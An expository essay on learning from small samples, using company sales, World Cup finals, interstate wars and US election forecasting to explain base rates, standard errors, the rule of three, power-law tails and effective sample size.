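# Learning from Small Samples: What a Few Rare Events Can Teach

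## What makes an event too rare to learn from?

Learning from small samples means drawing conclusions from a handful of cases, where a *case* is one occurrence of an event or decision. The problem arises when important decisions rarely come up, as in selling a company, playing a championship final, buying a rival firm, treating an unusual illness, or going to war. Two or three cases usually support only weak conclusions, but people still need to decide, and much of the research concerns what else they can use.

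A founder might spend fifteen years building a company and then sell it. The sale involves perhaps a dozen decisions the founder has never made before, such as when to sell, whether to invite several bidders or negotiate with one, and how much of the price to accept in the buyer's shares. By the time the founder learns how those decisions turned out, there is no company left to sell. The law firm Bradley, in *When It Comes to Selling Your Business* (2023), tells owners that most of them go through a sale just once. Bradley advises sellers and has a commercial interest in stressing their inexperience, but the statement is plausible. Even in shops and local services, where starting again is comparatively cheap, repeat owners are a minority. Lafontaine and Shaw (2016), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, found that people who open one business after another ran 25.6% of the retail businesses that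 opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011.

A national football team that hopes to win the World Cup also has few finals to learn from. There have been 23 since 1930, counting the deciding match of 1950, and only 13 countries have played in one. Germany has played in the most, with eight. In July 2026 Spain beat Argentina 1–0 with a goal in the 106th minute, as the picture report *PHOTOS* (2026) by PBS News records. Spain has now played in two finals, sixteen years apart, and won both. The Netherlands has lost all three of its finals. Coaches get even fewer chances. Didier Deschamps, who has managed more World Cup matches than anyone else, took France to two finals, winning in 2018 and losing in 2022.

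Psychology and organisation studies came to the problem separately. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that even trained scientists expect a small sample to resemble the whole population far more closely than it does, and so trust a few observations too much. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, the organisation scholars March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations that have few observations but still need to learn from them turn infrequent events into interpretations of their own history.

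### Rare for one person, rare for everyone

Company sales are common, even though they are rare in any one founder's life. In the *2025 Annual Global M&A Report* for the data firm PitchBook, Walters, Moura and colleagues (2026) estimated that a record 50,810 mergers and acquisitions took place worldwide in 2025. About 95% of acquired businesses are private companies. Someone has already faced almost any choice that a founder faces in a sale, and a lawyer or banker who specializes in company sales may have seen it many times.

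US presidential elections are rare for everyone. Only 60 were held between 1788 and 2024, and no adviser, party or foreign government has more to study. Of those, 33 came before the constitution guaranteed women the vote nationwide, so even the full list mixes rather different events. Great wars are rarer still. The Marine Corps Association's *MCDP 7*, an article on US Marine doctrine, describes armed forces as organisations that "rarely get to practice their profession". An officer who has never fought a great war cannot learn from colleagues' experience of one, since they have not fought one either. They can still study history, and the article supports this by quoting the British historian Michael Howard, who held that wars are more like one another than like anything else people do. If Howard was right, a war from another century is still usable evidence, although the weapons have changed.

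People who rarely see an event can learn from other people's cases only if the event is common in the world. Statisticians use the term *pooling* for treating cases from different people or periods as one sample. Rural ambulance crews do this informally. In the interview study *Ambulance nurses' experiences as the sole caregiver with critical patients*, nurses named critically ill children and blocked airways as rare events, and said that each of them needed a long time to gather experience of such emergencies. Newcomers relied on colleagues instead. If each of twenty nurses sees a critically ill child once in five years, the twenty together see four a year.

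Founders have a harder time learning from other companies' sales, because buyers and sellers keep most prices private. The US National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2026), counted 1,396 acquisitions of venture-backed companies in 2025, and only 13.8% of them, or about 193, had a public price. Those 193 are probably not typical, because large deals are difficult to keep quiet. NVCA lists 31 acquisitions above $1 billion. If all 31 are among the deals with public prices, about one in six of those deals was above $1 billion, compared with about one in 45 of all the acquisitions.

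The World Cup final is harder to classify. It is rare for everyone, with 23 played in 96 years, but leagues, continents and schools hold cup finals every season. Whether Spain's coach has 23 cases to draw on or many thousands depends on a judgement about which of those matches resemble a World Cup final. Whether the event counts as rare therefore depends on that judgement as much as on how often the World Cup is played.

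### Three things that experience might teach

People want at least three different things from past cases, and a shortage of cases limits each in its own way.

People may want to know how often something happens. For example, a founder who has agreed on a price for their company may want to know how often buyers withdraw before signing. The founder's one sale can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, and neither is believable. Other people's cases are most useful for this kind of question, because it is about sales in general, not the founder in particular.

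Borrowing stops helping when an outcome is so rare that even a large collection does not contain it. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) studied the probability that the next case will be of a type that has not yet appeared in the sample. They proved that no method can estimate this probability with a small relative error for every possible distribution of outcomes. Guaranteeing a small relative error requires an assumption from outside the data about how quickly outcomes become less likely as they become more extreme. Relative error matters because a small absolute error can still be large compared with the true probability. If an insurer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the insurer will charge a hundred times too much.

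People may also want to know which of two methods works better. A founder who invites several bidders never finds out what a single buyer would have paid in a private negotiation. One sale shows the result of one method, so a comparison needs cases of both, and enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation of any difference in results. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a psychologist who offers five infants a choice of two toys and sees four of them choose the same one. Many researchers would start to believe that the infants prefer that toy. But if the infants choose at random, at least four of them pick the same toy in 12 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or three times in eight.

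Finally, they may want to know how good a particular person is. Borrowed cases help least with this question. Fifty thousand other sales can show what sellers generally receive, but not whether this founder negotiated well. The founder's own record is a single price, which combines the effects of skill, luck, timing and the quality of the company. The same difficulty arises in sport. As France's coach, Deschamps won 20 of 27 World Cup matches, including one of two finals. Someone judging how good he is at finals can use only those two matches, or can assume that a final calls for the same abilities as a group match against a weaker side and use all 27. Two matches are very little data, but the full 27 are data about a slightly different question.

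### The statistical terms

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs across a whole group of cases. NVCA recorded 1,463 "exits" in 2025, an exit being the point at which a company's investors can turn their shares into money. Of these, 49 were stock-market listings, so the base rate of a listing among exits was 3.3%. A founder who hopes to list a company might start from that figure, but the chance for a young company is lower because the figure leaves out companies that never reached an exit.

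The *reference class* is the group of past cases whose base rate someone uses to judge a new one, and the choice of group can change the rate. Penalty shoot-outs have decided three of the 23 World Cup finals, which suggests a base rate of 13%. But the rules have sent a drawn final to a shoot-out only since 1986. Before that, the two teams would have replayed the match. Only the 11 finals from 1986 onwards could have ended on penalties, and three in 11 is 27%. A team deciding how long to practise penalties should use the higher figure.

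An *independent repetition* is a further case whose outcome does not depend on the outcomes already seen. Two photographs of the same coin toss record only one repetition. Real cases are often less independent than they look. If an owner sells two subsidiaries to the same buyer in the same week, an over-generous buyer will probably overpay for both, so the second price adds little information to the first. Independence also makes it possible to multiply probabilities. A team with an even chance in each of two independent finals wins both with probability ½ × ½, or one in four, so about a quarter of such teams would match Spain's perfect record after two finals. The sixteen years between Spain's finals make their independence more plausible, but a different generation of players won the second one, so it is less clear that the two matches are evidence about the same team.

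*Variance* measures how widely outcomes scatter, and is the average squared distance from their mean. If a win counts as 1 and a defeat as 0, and the team has an even chance of winning, the mean is 0.5. Every result lies 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. For any yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the chances are even. Close contests therefore give the noisiest yes-or-no evidence, and finals between two strong teams tend to be close.

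The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. For a proportion, such as the share of finals that a team wins, the formula is

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of independent repetitions. The formula follows from the variance in two steps. The variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of wins in *n* finals has variance *n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the wins by *n* to get a share divides the variance by *n* squared, which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root turns squared distances back into ordinary ones. With *p* = 0.5 and four finals the standard error is 0.25. A team that truly wins half its finals will typically show a record 25 percentage points away from the truth after four of them. With 100 finals the figure falls to 5 points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes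 four times as many cases.

The formula needs the true *p*, which nobody knows, so people commonly use the observed share instead. This works badly with tiny samples. Spain's observed share is 100%, so *p*(1 − *p*) and the standard error are both zero, as if two matches were enough to know *p* exactly. Using *p* = 0.5, the most cautious value, gives a standard error of about 35 percentage points.

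Comparing two methods takes more cases than measuring one rate. Suppose a researcher has 100 agreed company sales, and about half of all such sales go through. The standard error of the overall completion rate is 5 percentage points. The researcher then compares the completion rates of the 50 sales with several bidders and the 50 with one. Each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 10. Reducing that error to 5 points would take 400 sales in total. The founder, with only one sale, cannot make the comparison.

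A *prior* is what someone believes before seeing a new case, and a *posterior* is what they should believe afterwards. Suppose every finalist is either a strong team, which wins three finals in four, or an average team, which wins one in two. A supporter thinks their team is equally likely to be strong or average, and then it wins a final. If 100 strong teams and 100 average teams each played one final, 75 of the strong teams and 50 of the average ones would win. Of those 125 winners, 75 are strong, so the supporter's belief that their team is strong should rise from 50% to 60%.

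A second supporter has looked up the base rate and found that only one finalist in ten is strong. Out of 200 finalists, 20 are then strong and 180 average. If each plays one final, 15 of the strong teams and 90 of the average ones win, so the same victory raises this supporter's belief that the team is strong from 10% to about 14%. The win is equally good evidence in both calculations, since a strong team is 1.5 times as likely to win as an average one. Statisticians call that number the *likelihood ratio*.

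## How much can one, three or ten outcomes tell you?

Suppose there are two methods of selling a company, one that ends in a completed sale 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. A founder about to hire a broker thinks the broker is equally likely to use either. Then the broker completes a sale for somebody else. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, as it was for the strong team's win, so the founder's belief that the broker uses the better method also rises from 50% to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

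Each further independent success multiplies the odds by 1.5. After three successes in a row, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, and after five they are 7.6 to 1, or 88%. But even the better method produces five sales in a row only 8% of the time.

A sale that falls through has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds, which cancels one success, so only the lead of successes over failures matters. In ten attempted sales, the better method typically completes six and loses four. That lead of two makes the founder 69% sure that it is the better method. Two completed sales and no failures would give the same result. But one time in six the better method has more failures than successes, which favors the wrong method, and one time in five it has as many of each, which leaves the founder where they started. To be 95% sure, the founder needs a lead of eight. The better method's lead grows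 by one every five sales on average, so this takes about 40 sales.

A gap of 20 percentage points is also large. If the rival method succeeds 50% of the time instead of 40%, one success raises the founder's confidence from 50% to only 55%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 sales on average.

### How many cases it takes to be sure

Researchers usually plan a study by choosing a *significance level* and a *power*, then working out how many cases they need. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the test will find a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is how often it will detect a real difference of a given size.

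Take a team that truly wins 60% of its finals, and a sceptic who thinks it wins 50%. If the sceptic is right, the standard error of the team's record after *n* finals is 0.5/√*n*. At the 5% level the record has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% before the test rejects the sceptic's view. The team's actual record scatters around 60%, with a standard error of 0.49/√*n*. For that record to clear the threshold 80% of the time, 60% has to lie a further 0.84 of these standard errors beyond it. The gap of 0.10 therefore has to cover both distances:

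0.10 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / √*n*

This gives √*n* = 13.9 and *n* = 194. A team that reached every World Cup final would need more than 770 years to play 194 finals.

Telling 60% from 55% takes 770 cases, compared with 194 for telling 60% from 50%, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Both figures assume that the comparison rate is already known. A researcher who has to measure both rates, as when comparing two methods of selling, needs about 388 sales by each method to tell 60% from 50%, and 1,534 by each to tell 60% from 55%.

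With ten finals, a team has to win at least nine before the test rejects an even chance at the 5% level, and a team with a 60% chance of winning each final does that about one time in 20. With five finals, even winning all of them isn't enough, because a team with an even chance wins all five or loses all five one time in 16, which is more than 5%. Germany played eight finals and would have had to win them all.

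People who have to choose can often manage with less evidence. Suppose a founder must hire one of two brokers who have each handled ten sales. One completes 60% of sales on average and the other 50%. The better broker will have the better record 59% of the time, the same record 16% of the time and a worse one 25% of the time. Hiring the one with the better record, and tossing a coin if they are level, picks the better broker about two times in three. Picking at random would be right only half the time, so the records are useful even though the difference between them will almost never be statistically significant.

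### Records with no failures

For a broker who has never lost a sale, the useful question is how high the true failure rate could be without making such a clean record very surprising. If each sale fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* independent sales is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. In Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, surgeons recommended it to other surgeons for operations with no recorded complications, and stated it for more than 30 patients. Below that number the approximation gets worse quickly, and it is easy enough to solve the equation exactly:

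| Cases, none of them a failure | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

Three clean sales are therefore compatible with a method that fails more often than it works.

These limits are deliberately pessimistic, so they can mislead people who use them as estimates. The paper *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several risks. Suppose a sale has three stages, and none has ever failed in 30 attempts. Each stage's failure rate has an upper limit of 9.5%, and combining the three limits gives a 26% chance that something goes wrong. But if all three stages really failed that often, the chance of 90 clean attempts would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Applying the exact method to the three stages together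 gives an upper limit for the whole sale that is also 9.5%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related objection. It recommends starting from a prior that includes everything already known about the risk, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors that try to assume nothing still require a choice, because they can give different estimates. After ten cases with no failures, a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 8.3%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%. The difference would be negligible in a large sample, but here one estimate is almost twice the other.

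The same arithmetic explains why experienced people can disagree about a risk. Suppose one buyer in 20 withdraws on the day of signing. The chance of ten sales without a withdrawal is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Out of 100 brokers who have each handled ten sales, about 60 have never seen a withdrawal. Another 32 have seen one and would put the rate at 10%. The remaining 8 or 9 have seen at least two. None of them can get the true rate of 5% from their own record, because that would take half a withdrawal in ten sales. A broker would need 59 sales to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one withdrawal.

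### When a few payoffs are very large

So far every outcome has been a success or a failure. Sale prices vary much more, and a rare outcome can make up most of the average. Suppose 19 sales in 20 bring $1 million and one in 20 brings $81 million. The average price is $5 million, but no sample of ten sales has an average near that. Of people who have seen ten sales, 60% have seen no large one and observe an average of $1 million. Another 32% have seen exactly one and observe $9 million, and the rest observe $17 million or more.

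The standard error of an average is √(variance/*n*), where *n* is the number of sales. The variance here is 304 (in millions of dollars, squared), so with ten sales the standard error is $5.5 million, which is more than the average. Reducing the standard error to $0.5 million would take 1,216 sales.

Real sales are skewed too. The venture capital association counted 1,396 acquisitions for 2025, of which 31 were above $1 billion. A random sample of ten would have an 80% chance of including none of the 31. It could still give a good idea of the typical price, because the median, the middle price in a ranked list, hardly depends on the largest deals. A founder who will sell once may care more about the median, but an investor with shares in a hundred companies cares about the average, which takes many more sales to learn.

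Some quantities are so skewed that their average may never settle as more data comes in. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary United States in which heights follow a *power law*, meaning that the probability of a size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power, −α. The average height is still about 1.7 metres, as in reality, but 180 million people are 17 centimetres tall and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would record long runs of tiny people before a giant changed the average completely.

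When α is below 3, the variance is infinite and the standard error formula doesn't work. When α is 2 or less, the average is infinite too. Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated α at 1.53 for battle deaths in large wars. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) also concludes that the average may be infinite for wars. A real war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it depends mostly on wars larger than any that has happened.

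### Why uneventful cases add so little

A large sample does not solve the problem if it contains few of the events that matter. For example, a data firm might have records of 20,000 sales, 50 of which ended in a lawsuit, and want to know whether some feature of the buyer is associated with lawsuits. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) studied this kind of question with simulated data.

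In one experiment every observation had a yes-or-no outcome and one measurement. The measurement averaged 0 where the rare event happened and 0.3 where it did not, with a variance of 1 in both groups. Huang and colleagues held the number of events at 50, increased the total number of observations from 100 to 20,000, and ran each setting 1,000 times. They then held the total at 20,000 and increased the number of events. For the ordinary correlation test at the 5% level, the power was as follows:

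| Events | All observations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 56% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 56% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 85% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 100% |

Going from 1,000 observations to 20,000 added two percentage points, while 50 more events added 28. This is because the test in effect compares the average measurement in the two groups, and the variance of the difference is 1/(events) + 1/(uneventful observations). With 50 events, the first term is 0.02. The second is also 0.02 with 50 uneventful observations, but only 0.001 with 950. Collecting more than that barely reduces the variance, and the standard error cannot fall below √0.02, or 0.14. A true difference of 0.3 is only about twice that, so the test misses it nearly half the time.

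Researchers can therefore discard most of the uneventful observations and lose little power. In a second experiment, with 100 events among 100,000 observations, a version of the test that kept all the events and about 2,000 of the others had 84% power, compared with 85% for the full data. Huang and colleagues also tried the approach on a real dataset of 143 events and 16,449 other observations about p53, a gene that helps suppress cancer. Keeping about five uneventful observations for each event led to the same conclusions as the full data in roughly 0.2% of the computing time.

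Uneventful cases are still needed to show how rare an event is. A record of 100 cases without an event puts a much lower upper limit on its rate than a record of ten. Once some events have occurred, though, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of events. For a rare event, the standard error is about the rate divided by √*k*, where *k* is the number of events. With four events, the typical error is about half the rate, whether they came from 400 cases or 4 million. This assumes the events are independent, since related events provide less information.

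### The peace since 1945

People debating whether war is in decline also have few events to go on. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace" because the great powers had not fought each other directly again. Clauset asked whether this peace could be luck.

Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 onwards, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories that kept the real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the real sizes, so a war was equally likely to be large whenever it began. Of these histories, 62% had a period of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

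That figure covers a calm period at any point in the two centuries, rather than the last 64 years in particular. If each of the 24 large wars had been equally likely to begin in any of the 181 years, five or fewer would have begun in the last 64 about 10% of the time. A count that low is a little surprising, but not enough to rule out luck.

Clauset also calculated that the calmer pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. Likelihood ratios help to explain the long wait. A year in which no large war begins is only 1.1 times as probable in a world that averages one large war every 12.8 years as in a world that averages one every 6.2 years.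 A year in which one begins is about half as probable in the calmer world, so a single large war cancels the evidence from nearly eight years without one.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view about the very largest wars, which have happened once or twice per century. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller said another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before anyone could be confident that their rate had changed.

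Several statisticians disagreed with Clauset. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same database but modelled the sizes of all 95 wars, whereas Clauset's power law covered only the largest. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. In an earlier University of Oslo blog post, Hjort had looked at the 51 largest wars and found the clearest break in 1965. The 37 wars before then were deadlier than the 14 after, and a difference that large would arise by luck only 0.7% of the time.

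That 0.7% overstates the evidence, because Hjort picked 1965 for having the sharpest contrast, and a search through many dates will often find one by luck. Hjort's general check for a change at any date did not reach significance, and a more sensitive version gave 6%. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around both 1910 and 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess for the break, but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. With so few large wars, it is easier to find signs of a change than to date it.

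The most substantial reply, *After the Hemoclysm* by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses different data. It argues that Clauset's list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, because for that period the list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. The paper uses a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which also includes many colonial and civil wars. Up to 1950, these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size, about 40 were expected and 28 began, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

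Evidence about the largest wars was much weaker. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown among the deadliest quarter, but their test could easily have missed one. Even for wars above the median size, which are about twice as common, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a real slowdown of 30%. So Clauset's result is compatible with either a sizeable fall in the risk of large wars or no fall at all. Clauset accepts part of this, writing that the modest number of wars is probably one reason the wait is so long.

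The two sides also measure the size of wars differently. Spagat and colleagues find a clearer decline when they divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this will nearly always produce a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Data on more wars would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what to measure. However, Clauset said in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model that included who fought, where and why could perhaps shorten the wait of 100 to 140 years. That estimate uses only the dates and sizes of wars.

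## When do many observations count as only a few?

Real cases often share a cause. In the 2024 US presidential election, the polls were close in seven states, and Donald Trump won all seven. If the states had been independent coin tosses, he would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning them all. But pollsters tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, recalled that the forecasters Nate Silver and Elliott Morris had warned beforehand that an ordinary polling error could give all seven to either candidate. In 2024 the polls were off by about 2 percentage points, which was enough for a sweep. Treating the seven results as separate cases therefore mostly means counting one polling error seven times.

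The *correlation* between two outcomes, written ρ, measures how closely they go together. It is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always match. If two events each have an even chance of happening, independent outcomes match half the time, and those with a correlation of 0.2 match 60% of the time. Even this seemingly weak correlation has a large effect when there are many cases.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. If every pair of cases has the same correlation, it is

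effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases and ρ is the overlap between any two of them. Each case overlaps with *n* − 1 others, for a total of (*n* − 1)ρ, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the case itself. Overlap multiplies the variance of the average by the whole denominator, because correlated errors cancel less than independent ones.

The formula gives *n* when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. The 50 states and Washington, DC, make 51 results. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.2, they count as 51/11, or about 4.6, independent cases. Ten states would count as about 3.6, and a thousand as about 4.98. Adding more states would never raise the total above 5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows.

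### Founders who sold in the same boom

Suppose a founder asks 30 people who sold software companies in the same boom year whether they got their asking price. Buyers had plenty of money that year, which helped all 30 sellers, so their answers are correlated, say at 0.3. The 30 answers then count as only 3.1 independent ones. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for the share who did get their price, but the correct figure is about 28.

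The founder would learn more from six people who sold in six unrelated years. Thirty people spread evenly over those six years would count as 13.6 independent observations.

The founder cannot detect this problem using answers from a single boom. If 27 of the 30 sellers got their price, they cannot tell whether sellers usually do or that year was unusually good. Estimating ρ requires cases from several years, because ρ depends on how much the years differ from one another.

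Shared conditions do less harm when the founder wants to compare two methods. If 15 of the 30 invited several bidders and 15 negotiated with one, the boom helped both groups, so its effect cancels out when their results are compared. The standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, compared with 18 if the cases were independent. The effect cancels out only if the boom helped both methods equally. Inviting several bidders may work especially well when there are many eager buyers, and then the result would not apply to a quiet year.

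### How long it takes to test an election forecaster

Election forecasters publish each candidate's probability of winning, and many claim a good record. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how many elections it would take to check such claims. They began with a forecaster competing against a pundit who picks the winner by tossing a coin.

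They made three assumptions that favour the forecaster. The forecaster's chance of being right never changes, the pundit knows nothing of the forecasts, and successive elections are independent. They then calculated how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit:

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
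| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matters most, because the website FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly. After a single election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time is ahead of the pundit 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time and tied the other 50%.

Gelman did not see why the forecaster should need a 95% chance of being ahead, but the results do not depend much on that choice. The usual sample-size calculation, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, requires 29 elections for a 75%-accurate forecaster and about 780 for a 55%-accurate one.

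Each election also has 51 state-level results, which might seem to solve the problem. Grimmer and colleagues showed why they help so little. Score each state call as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one such score. If a forecaster calls *N* states in each of *T* elections, and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same election, then

variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(*N* × *T*) + σ²ρ/*T*

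The first term shrinks with more states or more elections. The second term does not depend on *N*, so only more elections can reduce it. For a single election, the formula is the effective sample size in another form.

For example, suppose a forecaster calls 75% of states correctly over four elections, with a correlation of 0.2 between calls in the same election. The first term is 0.0007 and the second is 0.0094, so the standard error is about 10 percentage points. It would be 3 points if the 204 calls were independent. With the same correlation, it would still be 9.7 points even with an unlimited number of states. Grimmer and colleagues add that real states are even less informative, because many are easy to call. Adding counties and precincts would not help much either, because neighbouring places tend to share polling errors.

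### Comparing rival forecasters

Beating a coin is a low standard, and newspapers and readers mostly want to know which forecaster is best. Forecasters give probabilities, so Grimmer and colleagues also used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a defeat), where lower is better. They imagined a favourite who truly has an 89% chance of winning every election and an "oracle" who always says 89%. The oracle needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better score than someone who always says 50%. This rises to 492 years against someone who always says 80%, and 2,588 years against someone who always says 85%.

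They report identical times for absolute error, the distance between the forecast probability and the result, but that does not follow from their formula. Under absolute error, the oracle beats anyone who gives a lower probability once the favourite has won more than half the elections, and after five elections there is a 99% chance that it has. A forecaster who always said 100% would also beat the oracle, so absolute error rewards false certainty and the Brier figures are more reliable.

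For a more realistic comparison, they took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew whole maps of state results from it, which kept the correlations between states. They simulated 40,000 histories of 1,000 elections each. In every election the model that generated the maps competed against four rivals, which were the forecasts of The Cycle and *The Economist*, prices on the betting market PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's own forecast from 2016. The table gives the number of elections before each rival became distinguishable from the true model:

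| Rival | Brier score by state | State winners called | Electoral votes, absolute error | Electoral votes, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 39 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 | 529 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 317 | over 1,000 | 302 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 44 | 33 |

Even with the quickest measure, it would take 56 years to expose a forecast that was four years out of date. The ranking of forecasters also depends on the measure. The Cycle is easier than PredictIt to tell from the truth by state Brier scores, but much harder by electoral votes. A forecaster can do better on the average state and worse on the national result, because a few large, close states decide the presidency.

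Grimmer and colleagues argue that the simulation must understate the true waiting times, since real conditions change. This is probably true for most of the comparisons, but it is not guaranteed. The simulation repeats the 2020 race, so two forecasters who happened to agree closely that year stay close. In other years they might disagree more, which would make them easier to tell apart.

### What vote margins add

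Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, objected that the comparison with a coin ignores most of the evidence because it counts only wins and losses, while forecasters also predict vote shares. Gelman had helped build *The Economist*'s forecast, and so had an interest in the question. A good model predicted both that Ronald Reagan would win in 1984 and that he would get about 60% of the two-party vote. Gelman argued that this kind of evidence already shows that a good forecast is clearly better than a coin.

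How much margins add depends on how close the contests are. The team that truly wins 60% of its finals needed 194 finals to stand out from an even team. If the margins follow a bell curve, as they roughly do in high-scoring sports, that team's average margin is about a quarter of a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) above zero. Using margins, it would need ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.253)², or about 122, finals. That is more than a third fewer, but still far too many.

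Margins help much more when one side is a heavy favourite. Telling a team that wins 95% of its matches from one that wins 99% takes about 160 matches by counting wins, because defeats are rare, but only about 17 by using margins. Similarly, the winner of a landslide election is easy to predict, but the size of the victory still helps show how accurate the forecast was.

Grimmer and colleagues recorded the errors of election forecasts that rely on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and whether a president is running again. From 1992 to 2020, the average of these forecasts missed the two-party vote by 2.1 percentage points in a typical election. Those eight elections were close enough that predicting an exact tie every time would have done almost as well, missing by 2.3 points according to the official totals.

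Forecasts that use polls did better. In the four elections from 2008 to 2020, FiveThirtyEight, the Princeton Election Consortium and *The Economist* missed by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast of an exact tie. Each of them beat the tie forecast in every election it covered. If polls were useless and each method were equally likely to be closer, the poll-based forecasts would still be closer in all four elections one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is decent evidence after 16 years, but it falls short of the usual 5% standard.

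So Gelman's claim holds more clearly for polls and for landslides such as 1984 than for fundamentals in close elections. Gelman conceded much of this, writing that if all future elections are as close as 2016 and 2020, national forecasts are not much better than coin flips.

A coin flip is also easy to beat on state results. Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight's forecast, pointed out that a coin-flipper doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Real pundits do know this, and Morris suggested a fairer comparison with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. In 2024 that pundit would have called 45 of the 51 results correctly. Doing better takes skill in the few states that change sides, and those states tend to change together.

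Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that a forecaster who started in 1980 and is right 85% of the time could not be distinguished from the coin-flipper until 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would take even longer to beat. The first point again relies on counting winners, so it does not answer the objection about margins. The second is stronger, and Gelman accepted it, since a pundit can match a forecaster just by repeating the forecast.

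### Why nobody can rank the reasonable forecasts

The two sides agree that election results cannot show which of several sensible forecasts is best. Using vote margins does not solve this problem. In the 2024 *Nature* article *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, Gelman estimated that a 10-point change in a candidate's chance of winning corresponds to about 0.4 points of the national vote. If one forecaster always leans 0.4 points further towards one party than another does, and results typically land 2 points away from the forecasts, detecting the lean would take ((1.96 + 0.84) × 2/0.4)², or 196 elections. At one election every four years, that is nearly 800 years. Gelman likewise wrote that it could take hundreds of years.

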